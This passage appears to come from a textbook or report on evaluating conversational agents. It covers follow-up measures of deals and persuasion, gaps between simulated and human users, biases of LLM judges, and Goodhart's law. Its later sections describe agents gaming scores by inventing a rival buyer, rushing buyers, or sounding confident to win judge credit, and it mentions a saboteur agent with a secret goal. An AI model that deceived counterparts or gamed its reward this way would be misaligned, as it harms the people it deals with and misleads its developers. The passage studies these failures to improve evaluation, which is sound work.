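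Giving money away may not improve the relationship much. In the equipment sale, the points students won had almost no correlation with how they felt about the relationship, and the buyers in Takenami and colleagues' study were often happier after paying more. If this holds more widely, an agent could improve the relationship cheaply by listening, explaining its price and answering questions promptly.

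To find out, an evaluator can fix the price and vary only the agent's manner, as Binkyte did when dividing tokens. If every agent sold the camera at $80, a higher rating could not come from a discount. Agent B already charges that price and tells the truth, so its buyers could like it for its price, its honesty, or both. It earns the owner $15 less per sale than Agents A and C, and because she has only one camera to sell, she may never benefit from the goodwill. A shop that sells cameras every week might earn the money back if enough buyers return.

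## What happens after the conversation: measuring long-term effectiveness

A homeowner who bargains a house painter down to a good price may find out months later that the painter used cheap paint. Hart and Schweitzer (2020), in *Getting to less*, use this example to criticise their own field. They surveyed five years of negotiation studies in five journals. About half involved services, but none of those examined how the bargaining affected the work that followed; the experiments ended once the participants agreed on terms.

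Most tests of dialogue agents stop at the same point. Going further takes a different design for each kind of later effect.

| What to follow up | A workable design | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Whether both sides keep the agreement | Assign counterparts to agents at random, then record payments, deliveries, refunds and cancellations for a fixed period | Deals also fall through for reasons unrelated to the conversation |
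| Whether a changed belief or intention lasts | Ask the same question before, right after and weeks later, and include a control group that talked about something else | Drop-out |
| Whether the counterpart returns, regrets the deal or complains | Track purchases and complaints, ask whether they would make the same choice again, or run repeated rounds | People return for reasons other than satisfaction, and many unhappy people never complain |
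| Whether a supported person is better off | Assign people at random to the agent or a waiting list, and ask both groups about distress and coping weeks later | Those who feel worst may stop answering |

The control group matters because people change even without the conversation. Someone who seeks support on a terrible day will probably feel somewhat better a month later, whatever the agent said. Extreme answers to any survey question also tend to be followed by milder ones, which statisticians call regression to the mean. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who strongly believed a conspiracy theory lowered their belief by 14.6 points after a conversation with an AI and by 1.4 points in the control group, so the conversation accounts for about 13 points.

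Drop-out is harder to fix. Suppose 100 people talk to a support agent, 60 of them answer a survey a month later, and 48 of those, or 80%, say they feel better. If none of the other 40 feels better, the figure for all 100 is 48%, and if all of them do, it is 88%. An evaluator can report both limits, but with this much drop-out the range is too wide to be very useful.

### Work done after the deal

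Hart and Schweitzer ran the kind of experiment they had found missing. They recruited 211 people to count letters in strings of text for an employer who was really a research assistant. Some participants negotiated their wage by chat, and the rest received a fixed wage of 250 points. The wage didn't depend on how much work they did, and they could stop whenever they liked. Each correct string supposedly earned the employer 5 points.

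Participants with a fixed wage completed 34.2 strings on average, compared with 24.7 for those who had haggled. The employer opened at 150 points and never went above 250, so haggling lowered the average wage slightly, to about 242. An employer would have saved about 8 points in wages but lost work worth about 47 points. An evaluator who looked only at the wage would have counted haggling as a small gain for the employer.

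People who had haggled were more likely to see the employer as a competitor, and this sense of conflict explained part of the difference in their work. In two later experiments, Hart and Schweitzer also measured trust, power and subjective value, but the sense of conflict had the strongest link with performance. Evaluations of agents that hire people or commission work therefore need a question about conflict as well as the usual questionnaire. But these experiments compared haggling with no haggling, so they don't show which style of haggling does the least damage.

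A negotiator's style seems to affect whether people keep a deal at all. Hart and Schweitzer cite earlier experiments in which people who had faced an angry negotiator were more likely to abandon an agreement for a competing offer. An evaluator could easily copy this design by waiting until a buyer has agreed to pay $80 for the camera, then offering him a similar one for $78 and recording whether he backs out.

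### Whether good feelings pay off later

The best-known long-term evidence comes from a study of job negotiations. In *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009) compared how people felt about their negotiations with their attitudes to the job a year later. Those who had reported higher subjective value were more satisfied with their job and pay, and less inclined to leave. The economic terms they had negotiated had no apparent effect on any of these, even satisfaction with pay.

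This was a survey, so the feelings may not have caused the later attitudes. A considerate employer probably negotiates considerately and is also pleasant to work for. *On the Wrong Foot*, from Vanderbilt University, describes an attempt to separate the effect of the negotiation from that of the workplace in a survey of 68 business graduates. The researchers controlled for the graduates' satisfaction with the deal and their view of how the company treated staff in general. Graduates who felt that their negotiation had been unjust were still more inclined to leave.

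The same researchers then surveyed 52 graduates just after their negotiations and again six months later. High-pressure tactics, such as offers that expire within days, made graduates feel unjustly treated, and those who felt this way were more inclined to leave. All these negotiations had ended with a signature, so the success rate would have been 100%. But only 31 of the 52 answered the second survey, so the results may understate the damage if those who had already quit were the hardest to reach, or overstate it if people with a grievance were the most willing to answer.

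Good feelings about one negotiation can also affect the next. In a two-round experiment reported in *The objective value of subjective value*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) found that people with higher subjective value after the first round did better in the second, even after controlling for their first-round results. Subjective value also predicted how keen people were to face the same counterpart again, but economic results did not.

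The person who felt good after the first round did better in the second. So if an agent leaves a buyer happy, the buyer may be the one who gains next time. Joint results also improved, so the buyer's gain need not come at the principal's expense, but an evaluator should record both sides' surplus in the second round to check.

A later study found the opposite effect when people moved on to a new counterpart. MIT Sloan's *Why Trump’s pride in his negotiating ability may be backfiring* (2017) reports that William Becker and Curhan followed employees of a transport company who negotiated fuel prices with a series of suppliers. A good result made them proud, and they did worse in the next negotiation. Those who had done less well often recovered. Business students who negotiated four times, each time with someone new, showed the same pattern, although pride explained it only for the men. MIT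 News' *When negotiating, pride goeth before destruction* reports that the effect among the fuel buyers did not last overnight.

The findings are compatible, because goodwill toward one person helps little with a stranger, while overconfidence carries over. "Repeated rounds" can therefore refer to two different tests. A shop with regular customers needs rounds with the same counterpart, while a company whose agent buys from many suppliers in a day needs rounds with new ones. The suppliers' staff may do worse in their next negotiation because of their good mood, and the company would never see that effect.

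### How long persuasion lasts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest follow-up of AI persuasion. British participants discussed a policy with an AI or a human persuader, and some of the human persuaders were champion debaters or professional canvassers. Between 5 and 10 months later, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again.

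| Persuader | Effect right after | Effect 5–10 months later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not detectable) | 5% |

The AI was still ahead, but its lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. Drop-out probably doesn't explain the remaining lead, because people who had talked to an AI returned at about the same rate as those who had talked to a human. The lead also remained when the researchers reweighted the answers and allowed for uneven drop-out.

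In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. When the same people had a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. This matters little to a charity that wants a single gift, but one hoping to gain regular donors would have been misled by the first result alone. The second result also doesn't show whether anyone regretted giving, because both happy and resentful donors may decide not to give again.

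Other studies have found anything from partial decay to none. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after one month. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported a reduction of about 20% in belief in conspiracy theories, and Nieman Lab quotes its finding that the effect was undiminished after two months. The studies differ in their models, subjects and starting opinions, so they don't establish a general rate of decay. Evidence against a specific factual claim may have a longer-lasting effect than arguments about policy, where people keep hearing the other side.

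The retention ratio, which divides the effect at follow-up by the immediate effect, is a convenient way to report durability. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a ratio of 1.02 after 14 days, so none of the effect had faded. But two weeks is too short to have revealed the decay in political opinions over ten months.

Both effects in the ratio have to be differences from a control group. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared a chatbot that tried to shift people's moral judgements with a neutral one. On an index of persuasion, the first chatbot scored 0.087 right after the conversation and 0.158 two weeks later, while the neutral chatbot's score rose from −0.020 to 0.030. The difference between the two grew from 0.107 to 0.128, or 20%. Without the control, the effect would seem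 to have grown by 80%. With about 50 participants, even the 20% growth could easily be chance.

Follow-ups can also change how methods compare. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared an AI tutor with a textbook for correcting false beliefs. The tutor had a clear advantage at first, but much of it had disappeared two months later, although both groups still did better than a control group. Testing only immediately afterwards would have overestimated the tutor's lasting advantage.

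### Agents that meet again

An evaluator can run repeated rounds between AI agents in an afternoon, but has to decide what the agents remember. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) point out in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* that an agent that has just faced a hostile counterpart starts its next negotiation unaffected. They propose using repeated rounds to test whether warmth gradually improves outcomes and whether the early gains from dominance disappear as counterparts grow resentful. Neither effect can occur unless the evaluator gives the agents some record of earlier rounds.

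In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate 20 projects in a row. Each project had five terms to settle, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail. After each negotiation, the agents rated how much they trusted one another from 0 to 1, and each agent carried only its own ratings into the next.

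The ratings were accurate. In the main setting, agents gave the saboteur the lowest rating in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth game. Yet without advice on how to use their ratings, they failed to agree in 47% to 64.5% of games, a rate not significantly better than that of agents with no ratings. Every game had a deal that suited all four honest agents, who could have passed it without the saboteur's vote.

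The main problem was that agents held out for more even with counterparts they trusted, accepting only about half of those counterparts' offers that were better than their BATNA. When Sarker and colleagues added instructions on using the ratings to propose and vote, Grok 4.1 Fast's agreement rate reached 68.5% in one setting, compared with 45.5% without ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained at most 16 points. Random ratings with the same instructions brought no significant improvement, so the agents needed both accurate ratings and advice on how to use them.

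A counterpart's trust is a poor substitute for measuring the next deal, at least when the counterpart is a language model. The agreement rate can also be misleading. GPT-5.4 Mini, run without step-by-step reasoning, reached agreement in 99.5% of games, but in most of those deals at least one party accepted less than its BATNA.

*LIFELONG SOTOPIA* tests agents' memory over longer histories. Pairs of characters go through 40 episodes together, and the agents playing them receive a record of the earlier episodes. When the record was a full transcript, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 achieved their goals less and less often as the episodes went on, sometimes because they confused the current goal with an old one. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 scored almost perfectly throughout when they received short summaries instead.

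Those near-perfect scores meant little, because an agent could do well in most episodes without remembering anything. The researchers then wrote five scenarios that depended on earlier ones, and every model's goal completion dropped sharply, while people's stayed high. Current models have much better memories than the ones tested, but an evaluation still needs episodes that depend on earlier ones. For example, if a camera shop's agent promised a buyer a discount on his next lens, the buyer should ask for it in a later episode.

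### What a returning buyer is worth

Suppose a shop uses Agents A and B to sell a steady supply of cameras, with the same reservation prices as before. Agent A closes a sale in 90% of its negotiations and earns $35 on each sale, so it makes an average of 0.9 × $35 = $31.50 per negotiation. Agent B closes 80% and earns $20 on each sale, so it averages 0.8 × $20 = $16.

Let r be the probability that a buyer comes back after an encounter. The shop can expect 1 + r + r² + … encounters with each buyer, which adds up to 1/(1 − r). Therefore

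lifetime profit = profit per encounter / (1 − r)

Suppose 70% of B's buyers come back each time but only 20% of A's do, because many of A's buyers discover that the rival buyer never existed. A then earns $31.50/0.8 ≈ $39.40 per buyer over time, and B earns $16/0.3 ≈ $53.30. If A's return rate stays at 20%, B earns more than A once its own return rate passes about 59%.

This result depends on what the return rate means. The formula applies the same rate to people who left without a camera as to those who bought one. If only buyers ever return, the chance of another encounter is 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% for A and 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% for B. The time between purchases matters too, since a shop may value a sale in two years less than one today.

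| Assumption | A's lifetime profit | B's lifetime profit |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may return | $39.40 | $53.30 |
| Only people who bought may return | $38.40 | $36.40 |
| Anyone may return, but each encounter counts for 20% less than the one before | $37.50 | $36.40 |

Under either of the stricter assumptions, lying is slightly more profitable. The formula leaves out refunds and warnings to friends, which would reduce A's profit, but a shop should stop inventing buyers whether or not B earns more.

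Agent C, which charges $95 and tells the truth, may be the better commercial choice. If it also made $31.50 per encounter, it would need a return rate of only 41% to match B's $53.30. The shop would have to measure whether buyers would return that often at that price.

Measuring the return rate takes a fair number of buyers. If 35 of 50 buyers come back to B, the estimate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 83% and includes the break-even point. If 70 of 100 come back, the interval runs from about 61% to 79%.

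### Returning without benefiting

A high return rate is good for the shop, but it doesn't prove that the buyers are better off. Some may return because no other shop in town sells used cameras. The Vanderbilt researchers similarly point out that in hard times, people with no other offers accept jobs at companies that treat them badly. A's buyers may also return because they never found out about the lie.

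To tell loyalty from a lack of alternatives, the shop could give a random half of its past buyers a voucher that is also valid at a competitor. If most of them still come back, they probably prefer the shop. If most use it at the competitor instead, the return rate mostly reflected how far away the next shop was.

In emotional support, a user's return can be a bad sign. Someone who talks to an agent every night may be getting better, or may have stopped calling friends and become unable to make a decision without reassurance. Someone who never returns may have given up on the agent or solved the problem. A company that measured success by returns would treat the nightly user as the better outcome in every case, and training the agent on users' approval could make this worse.

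Evaluators need to measure how people are doing as well as how often they return, using measures such as distress, contact with other people and confidence in handling the next problem alone. Comparing heavy users with light users won't show whether the agent caused poor results, because the most distressed people are likely to use it most. A better test randomly assigns people to different versions of the agent, such as one that encourages them to try the next step themselves and one that only comforts them. If the first group copes better two months later, that version helped more, even if people returned to it less often.

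## Simulated users and LLM judges: whether the numbers can be trusted

Suppose a developer reports that a camera-selling agent scored 9.2 out of 10 for reaching its goal. The sales were probably simulated. A language model played the buyer from a page of instructions, and each conversation ended when the two sides seemed to agree or the turns ran out. An LLM judge then rated each transcript, and the developer averaged the ratings from a few hundred conversations.

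Every step of a simulated evaluation can distort the result. The simulated buyer may give in too easily, reveal its price limit when asked, or put up with rudeness that would make a person leave. The conversation may stop before both sides have agreed to the same terms. The judge may reward polite or confident wording. Averaging over more conversations reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a bias that every simulated buyer shares, such as being too agreeable.

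### The same agent with people and with simulated users

The most direct comparisons use τ-bench, a customer-service test in which an agent changes flights or handles returns and a program checks the database afterwards. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people and kept the agent and the 165 tasks the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8%.

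The transcripts suggest why. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, a person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the task took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full, friendly sentences and finished in three. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

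Simulated satisfaction was also too high. GPT-5.1 completed the same survey as the human participants, about the same conversations. Its ratings were 1.11 points higher than theirs for the agent's human-likeness, on a three-point scale, and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use the agent again, on a five-point scale. It rated task success slightly lower than they did.

The gap in success can also go the other way. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) picked 18 τ-bench shopping tasks according to how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. On tasks where it had always failed, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Bad luck may explain part of the first gap, since an agent can fail a task of medium difficulty five times in a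 row, but it doesn't readily explain the second. These errors largely cancelled out in the average over all difficulty levels, which was 45.2% with people and 50% with the simulated customer.

A single simulated customer also can't show which groups of customers get worse service. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Scores also depend on which model simulates the customer. On the full set of shopping tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

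In persuasion, the choice of simulator can change which persuader looks better. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how well OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders could get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. The first target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and changed its choice only when the facts justified it. When persuaders had to find out what the target knew and wanted, people succeeded 29% of the time and o3 6%. When human participants played the target, with preferences assigned in the same way, o3 succeeded 51% of the time and human persuaders 34%. A programmed counterpart, like the one in TERMS-Bench, makes scoring exact, but people may respond to things that the program ignores.

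A language model playing the target can be swayed by mere repetition. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared six persuaders, one of which only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. It ranked second against an ordinary language model, ahead of several leading models, but last against a target that stored its beliefs as explicit probabilities and updated them after each argument. The researchers didn't try repetition on people, but a test in which it beats real arguments is probably not a good measure of persuasiveness.

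Bargaining experiments suggest that simulated counterparts are too accommodating. Vaccaro and Curhan summarise two sets of experiments. In one, language models reached deals more often than people did. In the other, models made cautious proposals that were usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. In *LLM Rationalis?*, sellers played by several small OpenAI models often disclosed their reservation prices early, against their instructions. An agent tested on such sellers doesn't need much skill to get a good price.

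### Building a more difficult user

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person can make it less realistic. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as they wanted, but also far too hesitant, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

Simulated customers sometimes forget their role and start acting as the salesperson. In *Sell More, Play Less*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) reduced these lapses from 17.4% with GPT-4o to 8.8% by training a customer model on more than 8,000 sales conversations involving human workers.

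*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tests companion agents with a simulated user whose openness depends on how the agent behaves. The user starts with surface facts. It talks about feelings only after the agent has accurately reflected something the user said, and about its deepest worries only after the agent has kept this up and handled earlier disclosures well. If the agent judges or lectures, the user retreats a level and becomes guarded about the topic. An agent therefore can't score well just by asking a lot of questions.

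One study proposes that a replacement simulator should preserve both the ranking of agents and the level of their scores. When a prompted frontier model replaced the benchmark's usual simulator, the ranking of 12 systems barely changed, but every score rose. A developer who required a fixed minimum score for release would therefore have approved weaker agents under the new simulator.

### What sways a judge

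LLM judges tend to prefer certain styles of response. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), assertiveness predicted a judge's preferred response 64.9% of the time, friendliness 64.3% and politeness 63.3%, where 50% would mean no connection. Depth and specificity predicted preferences about as well, so some of this may reflect better answers that also sounded confident.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) isolates the effect of style by holding content fixed. Four of five LLM judges preferred the version with headings, bullet points and similar formatting in 73% to 97% of pairs, while human annotators preferred it in 57%. Response order, a well-known source of bias in older models, had almost no effect on the judges' choices.

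Negotiators rarely use formatting such as bullet points, but a sales agent could easily learn to win credit from the judge by sounding warm and certain. Su and colleagues limit this by having the judge credit only progress that shows in the customer's own messages. If the seller announces a deal but the customer says he'll think about it, the seller gets no credit. This protects against an agent that overstates its progress, but not against a simulated customer who agrees too readily.

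### Checking the plan instead of the conversation

When a conversation is supposed to produce a plan, an evaluator can test the plan itself. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with HICO-Bench, a set of 180 everyday coordination scenarios. In one of these, two agents with private information might split a repair bill, find a meeting time or share equipment.

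In one scenario, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with tomorrow's client pitch. Both know that Leo may present only if Maya can't attend, but only Maya knows whether she can. If Leo immediately offers to present, he sounds supportive, but his plan fails if she can attend and just wants someone to check her slides.

After the conversation, each agent separately fills in a form recording what they agreed. A program then checks *feasibility*. The two records must match, meet both sides' private conditions and contain the right kind of outcome, which may be an agreement, a refusal or a referral to someone with authority. An LLM judge checks *integrity*, which is whether the conversation supports the plan. It looks for uncorrected false statements, repeated exchanges without progress, records that contradict what the agents said, and stray text from the form. A *verified success* passes both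 checks.

Each scenario comes in two versions that differ in one private fact, and no plan is correct in both. For example, Maya can attend in only one version, so if Leo always takes over, he will fail at least once.

Kang and colleagues tested 13 models on 240 tasks each, always with the small model Qwen3-8B as the partner. They also had a judge rate goal completion from 0 to 10, as in SOTOPIA. The table shows five of the models.

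| Model | Goal rating | Feasibility | Integrity | Verified success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 87.1% | 86.7% | 82.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 87.5% | 86.3% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 73.8% | 56.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 62.1% | 63.3% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.47 | 49.6% | 25.8% | 20.4% |

Of the 2,806 results with a goal rating of 8 or more, 1,010 (36%) failed verification. GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher goal rating than Gemini 3.7 Flash, but its verified success was 30 points lower. Qwen3.8-Max gave both the goal ratings and the integrity verdicts, so a judge can miss faults when prompted for a general rating but find them when prompted to check for specific violations.

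The 36% includes some plans that would have worked. In one conversation, two people needed a shared table at different times. Qwen3-8B wrongly said their times overlapped, its partner accepted this, and both then recorded workable bookings. The plan was feasible but failed on integrity. The rates also depend on a weak partner, since a strong model fails whenever Qwen3-8B fills in its own form incorrectly. This affects every model in the table, so comparing them is more informative than the percentages themselves.

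### Training on verified outcomes

Kang and colleagues then used the two checks to train Qwen3-8B. The reward was 0.8 for a feasible plan and 0.2 for integrity. It was given only at the end of the conversation, so it doesn't show which message helped.

Paired-Credit Policy Optimization (PaCPO) uses the two versions of each scenario to find out. After each turn, the training program asks the agent, outside the conversation, what plan it would record if the conversation ended there, and tests the answer in both versions. Before Leo learns whether Maya can attend, he will give the same plan in both versions, and it can fit only one. Once she has told him, his two plans should differ, and each should fit its own version.

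The program gives the agent's position after each turn a value:

Φ = 0.25 · m + 0.10 · (m − m′)

Here m is 1 if the tentative plan fits the version it came from and 0 otherwise, and m′ is 1 if the plan from the other version would also fit that version and 0 otherwise. The second term counts only once the deciding fact is available to the agent in both conversations. The agent receives the change in Φ as its reward for each turn, except the final turn, when it receives whatever remains of the total reward. If Φ is 0.25 after the first turn and 0.35 after the second, and the conversation ends on the third with a full reward of 1, the rewards for the three turns are 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65. These still add up to 1, so the agent can't increase its total reward by producing good tentative plans.

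With PaCPO, verified success rose from 20.4% to 28.3% (49 tasks to 68) after 384 training conversations. Two standard methods, PPO and GRPO, reached 25.0% and 26.3% with the same reward. PaCPO beat GRPO by only five tasks in a single training run, so the difference could be due to chance.

Most of the improvement was in integrity, which rose from 25.8% to 35.4%, while feasibility rose only from 49.6% to 52.9%. The model mainly got better at holding conversations that supported its plans, which is the part an LLM judge scores. With separate training on dividing campsite supplies, its agreement rate rose from 36% to 64%, and its average Nash product, as a share of the highest possible, rose from 27% to 49%.

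### How to validate a judge

The basic test of an LLM judge is to have several people score a sample of the conversations it scored, without knowing which model produced each one or what score the judge gave it. How much they agree with each other shows how closely any judge can be expected to agree with them.

| What the judge assessed | Agreement among people | Agreement between judge and people |
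|---|---|---|
| Sales performance (Su and colleagues) | 0.86 (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.86 (average correlation) |
| Customer satisfaction (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*) | 0.85 (correlation) | 0.85 and 0.83 for two judges (correlation) |
| Integrity in HICO-Bench (Kang and colleagues) | – | 82% of verdicts |

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, so the figures in the table aren't directly comparable. The sales study had eight annotators and 2,000 conversations, while HICO-Bench had two experts and 48. Those experts agreed with the feasibility program every time.

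Evaluators can also compare two judges. In HICO-Bench, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 agreed on 90% of 240 integrity verdicts. Qwen passed 30% of the conversations and Kimi 40%, so they would have agreed on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 54% by chance. The correction used in PARADISE gives κ = (0.90 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.78, which is good agreement. Yet in all 24 disagreements, Kimi passed a conversation that Qwen had failed. Replacing Qwen with Kimi would therefore have raised the pass rate by ten percentage points without any change in the agents.

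An LLM judge can also agree closely with human raters without measuring task success. In the satisfaction study, Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon asked three people to rate 150 customer-service transcripts without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. The LLM judges agreed with the raters about as closely as the raters agreed with each other. But 23 of the 40 conversations that people found satisfactory (57.5%) had failed, nearly the same as the failure rate for the whole sample (57.3%), so satisfaction gave no information about success. Another judge, which was given the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the database, was more useful, as only 20% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40.2% of all those it assessed.

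That judge also ranked 25 agents much as the program's success rates did, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were less than ten points apart, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time. Averaging four judges gave exactly the same error rate, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Declining to rank agents whose scores were too close to separate from noise cut the errors to 14.8% of the remaining pairs. Developers usually choose between similar versions of an agent, so a high correlation across a wide range of models shouldn't reassure them much.

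A judge may favour a familiar style even when model names are hidden. Claude Opus 4.8 rated Claude agents 0.75 points higher on a seven-point scale than GPT-5.5 did, after adjusting for each judge's general strictness. This comparison can't show which of the two was biased, so it is safer to add a judge from a company with no agent in the test.

### What a program can't check

| Question | Who or what should answer it |
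|---|---|
| Is the price within both limits? Do the two records match? Is the meeting slot free? | A program |
| Did the agent contradict its private instructions? Does the conversation support the recorded deal? | An LLM judge that can see the private facts, with people checking a sample |
| Does the buyer trust the seller? Did he feel pressured? Does he regret the deal? | The buyer |

An LLM judge belongs in the middle row only if it has the facts it needs. PieArena gave those facts to its lie judge but not to its reputation judge.

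Programs apply their rules consistently, but they check only the conditions written into the scenario. If a camera scenario specifies only the two price limits, an $80 sale passes even if the buyer said he needed the camera by Friday and the seller will ship it in three weeks. Maya and Leo's plan passes if she can attend, even if she has told him she dreads this client. Kang and colleagues accept this limit and leave out emotional support because it has no well-defined final outcome to check.

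Rule-based checks can also reject good work. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's program marked as failures. In a third of those it marked as successes, they said the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. Bodhwani and colleagues treat such disagreements as evidence that satisfied people are mistaken, while Zhou and colleagues treat them as evidence that the program doesn't measure what users care about. Both are probably right some of the time. A customer can't see that a refund went to the wrong card, and a program that accepts only one exact database entry will fail an agent that solved the problem another way. Before trusting either people's judgments or the program's, an evaluator should read a sample of the conversations where they disagree.

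The people in these studies were also playing roles. None of the τ-bench participants had really missed a flight, and someone playing a buyer has no real purchase to regret. Measuring trust or regret properly requires real stakes, such as the donations in the persuasion experiments or the belongings in Anthropic's office market.

Few evaluators have the resources to do that for every version of an agent. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. The evaluator should report whether the ranking stayed the same. For the camera sellers, it would make sense to focus the human conversations on agents that the simulator scored almost equally, and on buyers who are curt, suspicious or quick to leave, since simulated users imitate these buyers worst.

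## What happens when agents are optimised for a score

A flawed score does limited damage when a developer uses it only to compare finished agents. It can do much more damage when the developer optimises for it, either by keeping the best-scoring of many versions or by rewarding an agent during training for raising the score. Both methods favour any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour the developer never wanted.

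The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975 while writing about British monetary policy. He observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Goodhart's law is now better known in a shorter form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. The dialogue examples here are invented.

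| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors | A developer tests 100 sales agents and releases the one the LLM judge liked best, but part of its lead is the judge's error |
| Extremal | A link that holds for ordinary scores breaks at extreme ones | Short conversations usually mean the agent understood the customer, but the shortest come from an agent that makes one offer and refuses to discuss it |
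| Causal | Someone raises the measure without affecting what it stood for | People who feel better often say thank you, so a support agent learns to ask for thanks |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | Buyers discover that an agent is rewarded only for closing deals, so they hold out for a lower price |

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the adversarial form in this list is too broad to be useful and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair, since a noisy judge makes errors even if nobody reacts to being measured. But the regressional form is the easiest to calculate, and it affects every developer who uses test scores to pick the best agent.

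### Why stronger selection picks more error

The simplest model of a proxy measure is

score = true value + error

Suppose the true quality of an agent's versions has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 4. If the two are unrelated and both follow a bell curve, the scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. When a version scores above average, we should expect 3²/5² = 36% of its lead to be real and the rest to be error.

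| Versions tested | Winner's lead over the average score | Real part | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 5.8 | 10.4 |

Testing 1,000 versions instead of 10 adds about 3 points of real quality and 5.5 points of error. The developer still gets a better agent, but not nearly as good as its score suggests.

The outcome can be worse if the judge occasionally makes a very large error. Suppose one version in 1,000 uses a phrase that makes the judge add 50 points. A developer who tests 10 versions will probably never see this error, but one who tests 10,000 will have about ten versions that use the phrase, and the winner will almost certainly be one of them. The developer is effectively choosing the best of those ten, so the real gain is about 2.8 points, compared with about 7 with an ordinary judge.

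El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage depends on how common such extreme errors are. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation does nothing for the true goal, and strong when it harms that goal. The strong version applies if the agent impresses the judge by making a false promise to the customer.

A developer who knows how noisy the judge is can correct for ordinary error by reducing the winner's lead to 36% of its measured size. No such discount works for the extremal form of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this form involves a sharp change in behaviour as optimisation increases, often with little warning.

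### Paying for pressure

In the camera example, the owner might train a selling agent with a reward of 1 for each sale and 0 otherwise. If the agent makes 80 sales in 100 negotiations when it is truthful and 90 when it invents a rival buyer, inventing the buyer gets more reward, so training makes the agent more likely to do it. The owner doesn't have to reward lying directly for this to happen, because any tactic that makes even one more sale per 100 negotiations than honesty gets more reward.

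Penalising long conversations makes this worse. Deng and colleagues subtract 0.1 for every turn that ends without success, so a sale on turn 4 would score 0.7 and a sale on turn 7 only 0.4. The agent can therefore score higher by hurrying a buyer who wants time to think. It also receives the reward before the buyer can discover the lie, ask for a refund or warn a friend, so none of these can reduce the reward.

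When the agent is rewarded for profit instead of sales, it no longer gains by selling below the owner's limit. But a lie that raises the price from $80 to $95 now raises the reward from 20 to 35.

### Negotiators that practised on a pushover

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook AI Research saw some of this in *Deal or No Deal* (2017), for which they collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided some books, hats and balls. Each person had a private value for each item. All the items together were worth 10 points to each person, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

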